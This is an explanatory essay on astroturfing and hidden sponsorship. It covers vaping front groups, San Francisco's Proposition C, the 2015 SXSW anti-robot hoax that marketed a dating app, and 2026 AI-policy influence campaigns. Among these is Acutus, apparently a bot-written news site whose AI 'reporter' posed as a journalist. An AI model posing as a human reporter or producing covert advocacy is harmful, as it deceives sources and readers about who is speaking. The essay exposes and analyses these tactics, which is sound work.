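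Other cases are harder to judge. We Vape, a British campaign, has said since 2022 that it is funded by donations from individual vapers. Tobacco Tactics' *We Vape* reports that the Consumer Choice Center paid more than $800,000 in 2023 and 2024 to a consultancy owned by the campaign's director, Mark Oates. The money went to his consultancy, not the campaign, so We Vape's statement may be literally true, like the Sierra Club's assurance that it "did not" take gas money. But it omits the payments a politician would most want to know about.

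In Colombia, Francisco Javier Ordóñez spoke against vaping restrictions at a congressional hearing as president of a vapers' association. He had received funding from Knowledge-Action-Change, a private company. The Examination's *In battle over e-cigarettes in Latin America, tobacco money quietly at play* reported that the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World backed the company and that, as of December 2022, the foundation's only funder was the cigarette maker Philip Morris International. Ordóñez may have held the same opinions without the money, but a legislator would have had to trace the funding through two organisations to find the tobacco company.

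Vaping's defenders accuse their critics of the same thing. McDonald repeated a claim that Michael Bloomberg's charity had paid some of the reporters behind the Le Monde investigation, through the University of Bath, on condition that they not reveal it. Bloomberg opposes flavoured vapes as well as coal. If the claim is true, the reporters should have disclosed the money. It would be a reason to check how they chose their targets, but it would not change the wording of Red Flag's e-mails, which a different newsroom obtained.

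### Proposition C in San Francisco

On 25 June 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted unanimously to ban the sale of e-cigarettes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reviewed. The agency had not yet finished reviewing any. Juul Labs, the country's largest seller of e-cigarettes, was based in the city and backed a ballot measure, Proposition C, to overturn the ban. The measure would have replaced the ban with age checks for buyers, limits on bulk purchases and rules on advertising.

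A committee called the Coalition for Reasonable Vaping Regulation ran the campaign under the slogan "Stop Youth Vaping". It said its members included small businesses, labour organisations, Democratic clubs and thousands of adults who had switched from smoking. Juul was its only donor. The company had given about $15.7 million by the end of October, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition C, Authorize and Regulate Sale of Electronic Cigarettes*. KQED put the total at more than $18 million.

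On 30 September Juul's new chief executive, K.C. Crosthwaite, said the company would stop supporting the measure. The campaign shut down, but too late to take the measure off the ballot. Glantz (2019), in *Juul suspends its campaign for SF Proposition C*, guessed that the company wanted to avoid an embarrassing defeat and to improve its chances of FDA approval, which its advertising claims about health were putting at risk. On 5 November the measure lost by 164,885 votes to 36,666, or 82 per cent to 18, after Juul had spent more than $400 for each vote in favour.

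Proposition C's defeat is weak evidence that voters punish astroturfing once it is exposed. Juul's donations were public record and opponents named the company throughout, so voters did not discover a hidden sponsor. The winning committee, San Francisco Kids vs. Big Tobacco, also presented itself as a coalition of "doctors, parents, and community groups" and also had a single dominant funder. About nine-tenths of the $7.3 million that Ballotpedia recorded for it came from Bloomberg.

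An outbreak of lung injuries probably mattered more. By early October at least 1,080 Americans had gone to hospital after vaping and 18 had died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco’s e-cigarette ban was bad. The industry’s fix is worse* (2019). Doctors had not yet established the cause, and none of California's cases had been traced to Juul, but the deaths gave voters a reason to keep the ban regardless of who was paying for Proposition C. San Franciscans had also voted to ban flavoured tobacco products in June 2018, well before Juul's campaign. A poll published before the election found 58.6 per cent of voters opposed to Proposition C, and nobody campaigned for it after 30 September.

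The newspapers' editorials show more clearly how Juul's role affected people's judgement. The Los Angeles Times called the city's ban "generally bad policy" because it left cigarettes on sale, but urged a no vote on Proposition C, partly because it was not a grassroots effort. The San Francisco Chronicle wrote that vaping was "by every expert analysis safer than smoking" and still called Proposition C "by far the worst idea on this ballot". Both papers distrusted the sponsor but were still concerned about smokers.

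They also had better reasons than the measure's origin alone. Proposition C would have stopped the city's elected officials from amending the new rules without another public vote, and it would probably have cancelled the ban on flavours. The company that chose those terms stood to profit from the law, which was a good reason to read them closely.

### Experts who favour vaping for quitting

Some scientists agreed with Juul about the ban for their own reasons. Neal Benowitz and Steven Schroeder, both professors at the University of California, San Francisco, criticised a policy that removed e-cigarettes from sale but not cigarettes. Ballotpedia lists their remarks among the arguments for Proposition C, although neither professor mentions the measure in the remarks it quotes. Such experts risk looking like a company's allies even when they have only reached a similar conclusion.

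There is little sign that such experts have lost their standing in medicine. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of e-cigarettes in August 2026. The charity Cancer Research UK funded the review, and the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health supported part of it. It covers 80 trials with 29,861 participants. Of every 100 people who try to quit smoking with nicotine e-cigarettes, 8 to 10 might succeed, compared with 6 who use nicotine patches or gum, according to Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*. The reviewers rated the evidence for that difference as high-certainty. They detected no serious short-term harm but wanted longer and larger trials.

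The Science Media Centre (2026) quoted the epidemiologist John Britton as saying that services for smokers should promote vaping as an option. British ministers and leading doctors had given similar advice when they announced restrictions on vapes in 2024, telling smokers that vaping was much safer than smoking and telling everyone else not to start.

This evidence is about researchers with public or charitable funding. It doesn't show how colleagues treated scientists who took money from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and nobody seems to have surveyed experts' trust in either group before and after an exposure. Experts also disagreed about vaping for reasons unconnected with front groups. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bloomberg's Millions Funded an Effective Campaign Against Vaping* (2021) reported that when Bloomberg launched a $160 million campaign against youth vaping in 2019,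 some public health specialists worried that it would discourage smokers from switching. The two sides differed in how much weight they gave to young people and to smokers.

Cochrane's findings support only part of the companies' case. They show that vapes help some smokers quit, but not that a particular ban on flavours or disposable devices would keep smokers on cigarettes, or that the benefit to adults outweighs the harm to teenagers. Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, the review's senior author, says in Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods* that there is "very strong evidence" that regulated e-cigarettes are substantially less harmful than smoking, and this evidence does not depend on the World Vapers' Alliance.

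### Why most British smokers think vaping is no safer

Smokers' views of the harm have moved the other way. *Changes in harm perceptions of e-cigarettes compared with cigarettes* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used monthly telephone surveys of people who smoke in Great Britain. The figures below are estimates from its statistical model.

| Smokers' view of e-cigarettes compared with cigarettes | January 2022 | January 2024 | June 2025 |
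|---|---|---|---|
| Less harmful | 32.4% | 21.0% | 18.7% |
| Equally harmful | 31.8% | 36.9% | 37.5% |
| More harmful | 16.9% | 28.5% | 31.3% |
| Don't know | 19.6% | 14.5% | 12.5% |

By June 2025 more than two-thirds thought vapes were at least as harmful as cigarettes. This belief may lead to more deaths, because smokers who hold it are less likely to switch and more likely to relapse. The question is whether the exposure of tobacco companies' front groups contributed to it.

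The timing of the earlier changes in how harmful people thought vapes were suggests that news coverage caused them. *Perceived Comparative Harm of Cigarettes and Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* found that American adults became more likely between 2017 and 2018 to think vapes were at least as harmful as cigarettes. *Trends in Harm Perceptions of E-Cigarettes vs Cigarettes Among Adults Who Smoke* found that the share of smokers in England who thought vapes were less harmful than cigarettes fell sharply in late 2019. Both changes came before the World Vapers' Alliance was founded in 2020.

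The fall in late 2019 coincided with an outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries in the United States. That year, 62 per cent of American news articles about e-cigarettes mentioned the outbreak, according to *Exposure to Negative News Stories About Vaping, and Harm Perceptions of Vaping*. Researchers later traced most of the injuries to vitamin E acetate, an additive in some illicit cannabis vapes that manufacturers do not use in nicotine e-cigarettes. *Association of the US Outbreak of Vaping-Associated Lung Injury With Perceived Harm* (Tattan-Birch, Brown and colleagues, 2020) notes that news reports often failed to make that distinction. The United Kingdom had only two possible cases, so English smokers almost certainly learned of the danger from the media.

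The decline after 2021 is harder to explain because Le Monde and the Daily Beast exposed the alliance that winter, while more British teenagers were taking up vaping and newspapers were reporting the increase. But the exposures probably reached too few people to matter much. If one smoker in twenty had heard about the alliance, and all of those who thought vapes less harmful had changed their minds, the share of smokers holding that view would have fallen by about 1.6 points. It actually fell by 13.7 points between January 2022 and June 2025.

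The Times published its report in Britain on 14 December 2023, which allows a rough check. If the exposure made smokers doubt that vapes were safer than cigarettes, the share who believed this should have fallen faster afterwards. Instead, the decline slowed from about 20 per cent a year before January 2024 to about 8 per cent a year after it. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the government announced its ban on disposable vapes that January and repeated that vaping was safer than smoking. Few smokers still believed this by then, which also limited how much further the share could fall.

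Distrust of the tobacco industry may still have an effect that these surveys cannot detect. A smoker who has never heard of the alliance may know that cigarette companies sell vapes, and may therefore dismiss any reassurance about vaping. This could help explain why accurate information persuades so few people, but it is a poor explanation for the sudden change in late 2019, because tobacco companies already had a bad reputation that spring.

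## The 2015 "Stop the Robots" protest that advertised a dating app

The start-up behind an anti-AI demonstration in Austin, Texas, in March 2015 used fear of artificial intelligence to get attention for a dating app, and its engineer admitted this within about two days. British American Tobacco and Juul had a financial stake in whether people thought vaping was dangerous, but the start-up had no comparable stake in whether people feared AI.

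### Two dozen marchers at a festival

On Saturday 14 March about two dozen people gathered outside the Austin Convention Center during South by Southwest (SXSW), an annual festival of technology, film and music. They chanted "I say robot, you say no-bot!" and carried signs reading "Humans are the future". Many wore blue "Stop the robots" T-shirts, according to Gizmodo's *Activists Stage Anti-AI Protest At SXSW*. International Business Times UK reported that the shirts quoted Elon Musk, who said in October 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon".

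The organisers described themselves differently to different reporters. Preston Cone told International Business Times that he co-led the Austin wing of an organisation based in Washington. He and a colleague, Christopher Gill, talked mostly about jobs, and Gill blamed robots for the difficulty of reaching a human at the bank. Other reporters spoke to "Adam Mason", a 23-year-old computer engineer whose group supposedly consisted of students at the University of Texas. Mason talked about control, saying that planes can fly themselves but a human is still responsible for landing them.

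The marchers' claim to be students made the protest somewhat more credible. Repeating Musk's warnings adds no information about AI, but the worries of engineering students who had studied the subject would add a little. International Business Times UK supported the marchers' credibility by telling readers who might take them for technophobes that several came from a university renowned for engineering.

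USA Today, Fox News, NPR and the BBC covered the protest. Much of the other coverage repeated USA Today, including Raw Story's *Anti-robot protesters descend upon SXSW* (2015) and a post on GeekWire. Hays (2015), writing for the news agency UPI, told readers that the gathering "wasn't a joke, but a serious attempt to raise awareness". Hays and at least two other writers said the march took place on Sunday, a day after it actually happened, which suggests they had not seen it. Much of the coverage therefore rested on a few interviews with the organisers.

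Fox 5 DC's television report *'Stop The Robots' protestors target artificial intelligence convention* contrasted Mason's warnings with the optimism of Chetan Dube, chief executive of IPsoft, which had just launched an AI product. Mason was also promoting a product, but viewers knew only about Dube's.

### How io9 found the sponsor

Some bystanders guessed at once that they were watching a marketing stunt. Such stunts were common at the festival. To promote the film *Ex Machina*, whose main character is an android, marketers had set up a fake Tinder profile that flirted with festival-goers before sending them to a page about the film. In *SXSW*, an article for Entrepreneur magazine, Lacina (2015) wrote that some people found the marchers' website too polished and their T-shirts too nice.

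A USA Today journalist asked the protest's leader directly whether it was a publicity stunt, and the leader said it was not, according to The Next Web's *Lies, damned lies and robots at SXSW* (2015), whose writer was standing nearby.

The science fiction site io9, now part of Gizmodo, first reported the protest as genuine and suggested that it might be "the start of a larger trend". Its staff began to doubt the story the same day. Gizmodo's *Yep, That Anti-Robot Protest At SXSW Was A Marketing Stunt* describes what they found. The group's web address was registered through a service that hides the owner's name, and there was no trace of the group before the previous week. Its spokesman and headquarters had both changed. The university registrar had no student called Adam Mason. Staff phoned the only Adam Mason they could find in the area and reached his mother, who said he did not study computer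 science.

None of this was proof, since privacy-minded students might well hide their registration and new groups have no history. The registrar's answer was the strongest evidence because it contradicted what the spokesman had said about himself.

The spokesman then admitted to io9 that he was Adam Williams, an engineer at TenthBit, which had organised the protest to promote an app called Quiver. The company had planned to leak the truth on the Sunday, but when the protest got far more coverage than expected, the marketing team asked Williams to wait. So for at least a day the company knew that news organisations were misinforming their audiences and chose to let them continue, which is harder to excuse than a prank that lasted an afternoon.

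### Quiver and the people who made it

According to the University of Waterloo's *Are you connecting with your love?*, TenthBit's founders were graduates and former students of the Canadian university who had started the company at Y Combinator, a start-up programme. Their earlier app, Couple, let two people in a relationship message each other privately. It had been downloaded three million times, according to Edmunds's *Dating App Quiver Stages Anti-Technology PR Protest at SXSW*.

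Quiver had users, rather than an algorithm, choose matches for other people. Each matchmaker received "arrows" to use for pairing strangers. If most matchmakers agreed on a pair, the app connected the two people and gave the matchmakers more arrows. The link to the protest was a pun in which "robots" meant the software that picks dates for people. A notice on the Stop the Robots website said that online dating had become "too mechanical and impersonal" and that humanising technology was "a real issue".

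Williams told io9 that he believed what he had said to reporters about wanting human morality to guide technology. He told International Business Times that the company wanted to talk about "some real concerns that we have" and to publicise "the little product that we're building". He regretted the name and the slogan about unplugging the robots, saying, "Maybe we shouldn't have chosen such a polarizing message." He added that a milder message might have gone unnoticed.

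He had an obvious motive to say that he meant it, since admitting he had lied to promote an app would have made him look worse. But his opinions were common among engineers that spring and he risked nothing by holding them, so he may have been telling the truth, even though the march was staged.

### Corrections that left out the app

Several outlets corrected their stories quickly. Kastrenakes updated The Verge's *Humans protest potential robot overlords at SXSW* at 9.20 p.m. Eastern time on 16 March, about two days after the march. Reason's *Anti-Robot Protesters Take to SXSW* had said from the start that the event "reads like a prank", and now added, "Yep. As suspected".

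Some editors punished the company by not naming its app. TechCrunch's update left the name out, according to The Next Web. The Register's *'What don't we want?'* (2015) refused to name or link to the app, on the grounds that this would encourage similar stunts. ZME Science (2015) called the stunt "really lame" and also omitted the name, but wrongly reported that the app used AI to match people. Lacina thought the protest had overshadowed the product. International Business Times, Edmunds and io9 did name Quiver, so the stunt was not a complete commercial failure.

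Other readers never got a correction, or got one late. Copies of the stories by Raw Story, GeekWire, Fox 5 DC and Hays have no correction. Robohub, a site for people who work in robotics, shared a Yahoo Tech video about the marchers on 16 March under the title *Drinking coffee with Stop the Robots, SXSW's anti-robot protesters*. Its editor didn't pass on io9's exposure until 1 April, in *Yep, that anti-robot protest at SXSW was a marketing stunt*.

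### A debate worth having

By the time of the march, prominent people had begun to warn about AI under their own names. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described a survey in which the most cited living AI scientists strongly expected machines to match humans at most professions this century, though they thought the date very hard to predict. In January 2015 Hawking, Elon Musk and senior figures from Google, Microsoft and leading universities signed an open letter on AI research. The letter focused on the possible benefits, including an end to disease and poverty, and called for research on how to achieve them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a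 nonprofit that promotes such research.

Nobody who signed that letter was asking to stop the robots. Mason told reporters that he wanted oversight and not a halt, but the protest's name, signs and chants suggested otherwise, and people responded to those. Ramses Alcaide, the head of a company developing brain-computer interfaces, spoke to the marchers and then told TechCrunch that slowing AI down "would be a disservice to humanity". He doubted that Musk would want to stifle progress either. Alcaide was arguing in good faith against a position that a marketing team had picked because it was provocative. If the stunt damaged the debate, it may have done so most clearly by giving sceptics a cruder claim to answer than the one Hawking and the AI researchers were making.

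The Next Web objected instead to the protest's lack of sincerity. A few days after the march, people demanding the right to carry guns openly demonstrated on the same spot, and the article found it sad that they were more sincere than "a bunch of geeks" calling for a debate about whether AI would kill everyone. The organisers said their concerns were real, but the article answered that the app was too important a piece of context to leave out of the interviews. It also warned that reporters who have been lied to once will not trust the same people again. Lacina, too, called the stunt a lost opportunity for the AI debate.

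After exposing the march, io9 still called Mason's questions about control "not bad" and argued that anything that gets people talking about the responsible use of technology is good. That is too generous, because much of the talk after the exposure was about marketing. But ZME Science did use the hoax to explain the subject. Its article described a thought experiment by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a very capable machine told to make paper clips ends up turning the Earth into a computer so that it can count them better. It also quoted a reply from Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot maker iRobot, who compared such fears to seeing better car engines and concluding that warp drives are coming soon. The article gave readers an argument and an objection to it, neither of which depended on Mason.

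### Polls before and after the march

If the exposure made Americans take AI less seriously, opinion polls from before and after it might show the change. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* reported a survey from December 2014. Monmouth University interviewed 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, about two weeks after the exposure. Business Insider India's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) covered a YouGov survey for the British Science Association, and Monmouth University (2023) repeated its 2015 questions.

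| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, December 2014 | Would AI lead to the end of humanity? | 27% probably, 50% probably not |
| Monmouth University, US, spring 2015 | Worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence? | 44% worried, 55% not |
| YouGov for the British Science Association, March 2016 | Is AI a threat to humanity's long-term survival? | 36% yes |
| Monmouth University, US, January 2023 | Same as in 2015 | 55% worried, 44% not |

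The first two rows do not show that concern rose from 27 to 44 per cent, because one pollster asked what would probably happen and the other asked whether people worried about what could happen. The age patterns also differed. In YouGov's survey, 38 per cent of people under 30 and 17 per cent of those over 65 expected the worst, while in Monmouth's the youngest adults were slightly less worried than the oldest. No survey asked the same question just before and just after the march.

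In Monmouth's survey, the 12 per cent of people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were the most likely to have come across the hoax. Of these, 44 per cent were worried, against 42 per cent of those who had heard a little and 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing. This gives no clear sign that the hoax taught people to dismiss the danger, but the comparison is rough. The group contained only about 120 people, so the survey could have missed a difference of several points, and people who follow AI closely have many other reasons to be more or less worried.

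Later polls show no lasting drop in public concern about AI. The share of Americans worried about AI's threat to human survival rose by 11 points between 2015 and 2023, more than sampling error can explain. By 2023, six in ten had heard of products such as ChatGPT, which gave them much more to react to than a street protest. General pessimism about AI predates both surveys. In 1987, 39 per cent of Americans told Cambridge Reports that AI would do more harm than good. The figures were 42 per cent in 2015 and 41 per cent in 2023. Quinnipiac University (2026) still found more concern than excitement about AI in March 2026.

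### Why so little followed

There is no sign that sceptics used the exposure of the hoax to support their case. Reason's article ended by directing readers to its arguments against fearing machine intelligence, but it did not rest those arguments on the hoax. Phil Libin, the head of the software firm Evernote, told USA Today that income inequality and global warming were more dangerous than robots, but he was responding to the march as if it were real. Brooks's objection concerned what computers can do. The people who complained most about the stunt wanted the debate to go well.

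Three things probably limited the damage. The lie lasted about two days, and many of the outlets that had spread it also reported that it was false. The public warnings about AI came from Hawking, Musk and other people whose identities nobody doubted, so exposing the marchers removed almost no reason to take the danger seriously. TenthBit also had no stake in the argument about AI, unlike the sponsors of accounts that posed as AI critics in 2026, so its exposure revealed nothing about the motives of anyone on either side.

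The marchers did not impersonate or belong to an existing group. Public protests against catastrophic risks from AI began only in 2023, so in 2015 there were no volunteers who had to explain that they were not advertising a dating app. The Next Web's writer worried about a loss of trust, which was most likely to affect other start-ups at the festival.

If sincere Texas students had tried to hold a similar march in 2016, they might have found it harder to attract reporters, and no poll would have recorded that. By the time large numbers of people did march, they had other ways to show they were serious. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) described walking from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's headquarters that July. He wrote that he joined because the organisers had a precise demand, that every major laboratory's chief executive publicly commit to pausing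 if all the others credibly did the same. He would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, which is roughly what TenthBit had staged.

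## Paid influencers, invented reporters and fake "doomers" in the 2026 AI debate

TenthBit staged its march to sell a dating app and had no stake in the outcome of the AI debate. The groups that journalists and watchdogs investigated in 2026 did, because new laws could cost their backers money. Most campaigns defended the AI industry, as Entergy's actors had defended a power plant, but one account pretended to oppose AI and posted violent images.

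### Leading the Future and its funders

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million for candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" (Piper, 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). Its contributions and commitments later passed $140 million, according to the newsletter article *The Influence Machine*, which lists as backers OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and investors Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Ron Conway. Its declared aims included opposing state AI laws, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*.

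Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the group. Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, the consulting firm that Meta hired to turn the public against TikTok (Transformer, *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*).

Build American AI, the super PAC's nonprofit arm, does not have to name its donors. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, attacks prominent critics of AI under his own name on X, according to Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*. The group has also claimed nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, whom it recruited through extensive paid advertising. These supporters may well agree with the group, but their number, like the 32,000 signatures that Students for Academic Choice collected, mostly measures how many people responded when asked.

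In June 2026, OpenAI said in a statement reprinted by the newsletter Obsolete that Brockman and his wife Anna had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It said it did not direct the group or "have visibility into their operations", and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." The company has also denied funding Build American AI. Also in June, however, Leamer referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter.

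The statement may be accurate. Brockman's $25 million was his own, and an OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" wrote that the super PAC and the company's policy staff held "entirely opposite views on certain issues". But OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies, according to a Wall Street Journal passage that Obsolete quotes. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, said congressional offices routinely described Leading the Future's positions as what "OpenAI wants". If he is right, OpenAI gets some of the benefit of the group's spending and some of the blame for its tactics, whether or not it has any say in them.

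### The reporter who offered only a written interview

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, received an e-mail from "Michael Chen" of a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen wanted comment on an AI bill in Tennessee and would accept only written answers. Calvin forwarded the e-mail to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies and publishes the site Model Republic. Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published on 24 April, is the main source for what follows.

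Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months without naming a single writer or editor. Johnston ran them all through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which classified 69 per cent as entirely AI-generated, 28 per cent as partly so and three articles as human-written. The site's code was better evidence, since detectors make mistakes. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box of suggested questions for "the AI interviewer". The site's records also showed that whoever ran it had published 42 articles that an automated reviewer had marked as needing revision. Johnston concluded that Chen was almost certainly software.

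At least one real expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, had answered. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with a site produced by "independent journalists".

The code could not show who was paying. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had quoted Hynes as a source, and some of its articles favoured organisations on his firm's client list, such as a drug manufacturers' trade group. Targeted Victory was also on that list. The articles on AI, about 15 per cent of the total, made arguments similar to Leading the Future's. They criticised state regulation and blamed journalists and grassroots organisers for recent violence against OpenAI.

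Each added link makes a chain like this less likely to be true as a whole. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that Novus ran Acutus, a 70 per cent chance that, if so, it produced the AI articles for Targeted Victory rather than another client, and a 70 per cent chance that, if both were true, Targeted Victory was acting for Leading the Future. The probability that all three were true would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the links "not a smoking gun".

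Leading the Future then provided better evidence itself. It said it did not use the platform and had not known of it before reading the article, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". It said it had since ended the vendor's contract. The statement, as Obsolete quotes it, does not name the vendor or describe its work with Acutus. Entergy and the coal coalition had also blamed contractors, and investigators in New Orleans could not prove what the executives knew even with access to company e-mails. Nobody has published comparable e-mails from Leading the Future.

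The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, said in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) that Leading the Future was "behind" Acutus. The admission does not establish this, since the site also published articles about pharmacies, cryptocurrency and Senate races that the super PAC had no obvious reason to commission.

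Few people seem to have read Acutus, which one reader called "largely inconsequential" in a comment under Johnston's article. Its articles may have reached more people than four links suggest, because the operators let other publishers reprint them for free and made the site easy for AI systems to read. A chatbot could have repeated an Acutus article to someone who had never heard of the site, though nobody has shown that this happened.

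Acutus could also do harm even if nobody read it. One article criticised John Sherman, a broadcast journalist who campaigns on AI safety, for saying on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. Acutus named the clients of his video business and said it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. It reported that one had "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him. Sherman did make the remark, and a genuine reporter could fairly have asked him about it. But his clients had no way of knowing that the questions came from a site that hid its owners.

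As of early August, Acutus had published nothing new since Johnston's article, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, told its supporters about the affair in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. It referred them to warnings from the AI company Anthropic and from Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI.

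### Five thousand dollars to worry about China

In May the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to warn their followers about Chinese AI. SM4, the marketing agency running the campaign, had tried to recruit her. It offered up to $5,000 a video, according to *The Influence Machine*. Influencers were to talk about what China's progress might mean for Americans' jobs, personal data and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Many of the people the agency approached made videos about family life for left-leaning women, an audience unlikely to seek out a super PAC's opinions.

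This link is much stronger than the one between Acutus and the super PAC because an agency working for the group made the reporter an offer. The Acutus link is inferred from shared clients. When Lorenz asked for comment, a Republican operative replied on Build American AI's behalf. An OpenAI spokesman told the New York Times that month that the company and the super PAC were separate entities.

The influencers were real people, and some may have believed what they said, so the campaign was closer to Meta's work against TikTok than to the sockpuppets in the crop dispute. American companies or their owners stood to gain from fear of a Chinese competitor in both campaigns, and the fear had some basis each time. Viewers who learned about the payments had good reason to stop treating the videos as evidence that ordinary parents were worried about Chinese AI, but not to conclude that Chinese AI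 was harmless.

### "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer"

People who dismiss warnings about catastrophic AI often call those who give the warnings "doomers". In June, Lorenz's newsletter User Mag published an investigation she wrote with Johnston about two anonymous X accounts. "Doomers are dumb" mocked critics of the industry, and "John Doomer" posed as one of those critics. The network's posts included memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome as punchlines.

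Two weeks before an attack on the property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an account called John Doomer replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". It also compared Altman to a caterpillar that "murders insects", claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling.

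These posts are the kind a false-flag account would make. People associated with the super PAC had blamed violent rhetoric from AI's critics for the attacks on Altman's property, and this account, which appeared to belong to a critic, posted such rhetoric. If one of their own associates ran the account, they were blaming their opponents for rhetoric their own side was producing.

That condition matters because the evidence about who ran the accounts is weaker than the headlines suggest. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* claims in its title that the super PAC paid. Its text says only that the accounts were "tied to people connected to" the super PAC, and that affiliates of the group, including Vlasto, were almost the only people amplifying the posts. Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, also amplified them.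 Sharing a post doesn't show that someone wrote it or paid for it. Obsolete says Lorenz and Johnston "connected" the accounts to Build American AI, which leaves open whether the group commissioned them, knew about them or merely employed someone who ran them. Neither Obsolete nor the Tech Oversight Project reports a reply from the group about the accounts, whereas the denial and the admission about Acutus are both on record.

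If almost all the amplification came from Leading the Future's own circle, few genuine critics can have mistaken John Doomer for an ally. The people most likely to see the posts already thought badly of doomers and were the most ready to believe that one would post a rifle.

### Why exposure does not undo an impersonation

Exposing a false-flag account should restore the standing of the side it impersonated, but only among people who hear about the exposure. Suppose 10,000 people see the picture of the rifle, and 3,000 of them conclude that people who worry about AI are dangerous. If the exposure reaches one in ten of those 3,000 and convinces everyone it reaches, 2,700 will still believe it. Even this may be optimistic, since in Pfau and colleagues' experiment, much of the press release's effect on the unwarned students remained after the exposure.

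The attack on Altman's property was also real, as were Sherman's remarks about burning data centres. Even after learning that one violent account was fake, some readers may remember only that AI's critics have a reputation for violence. Others may make the opposite mistake and assume that every threat from a supposed critic is a plant. That is bad for public safety, since some threats will be genuine, and it gives critics an easy excuse for ignoring extremists in their own movement.

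Genuine critics meanwhile have to answer for what an anonymous account says, because no organisation can prove that it has no connection with the account. Condemning it also takes time away from making the case for regulation. Acutus applied this kind of pressure openly when it reported that an adviser to Sherman's nonprofit had not replied to its questions and "did not denounce the calls for violence". This made the adviser's silence look like approval, although a sensible person might ignore a reporter they could not identify.

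People who dismissed the danger from AI because of a picture of a rifle committed the genetic fallacy, whether or not the account was real. Learning that it was false may restore their opinion of the critics without leading them to reexamine the evidence about AI.

### Who was helping Nvidia?

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI companies depend on. The United States restricts which chips Nvidia may sell to China because American officials fear that advanced chips would strengthen a rival. The company has lobbied publicly against tighter limits, but several campaigns on its side of the argument hid their sponsors.

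*Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reports that in January 2026 more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. They posted nearly identical criticisms within 27 hours, and two made the same typing error. A few weeks later, Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* reported similar posts against a Florida data centre bill. Johnston suspected Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers and had apparent ties to several of the accounts. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* called this "a reasonable guess". The shared typing error is very good evidence that the two influencers copied the same text, but it does not identify who wrote it or who paid.

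Better evidence came in November from Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* in Model Republic, which traced the links in influencers' posts. The links passed through an intermediate address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article. Many of the final addresses contained the tag "urban_legend", and any that named another source also named Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm that pays for clicks and sign-ups. From these links Dowdell identified at least two dozen campaigns about AI and more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid. Most of their posts gave no sign of being advertisements. Urban Legend declined to comment.

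The links identify the contractor much more clearly than its clients. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to David Sacks, who advised Donald Trump on AI. Several supported Nvidia's interests, including chip sales to China. But attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" were among the most common themes, and it would be odd for a group funded by OpenAI's president to pay for those. Urban Legend probably had several clients with conflicting views, so no single client should be held responsible for all the posts.

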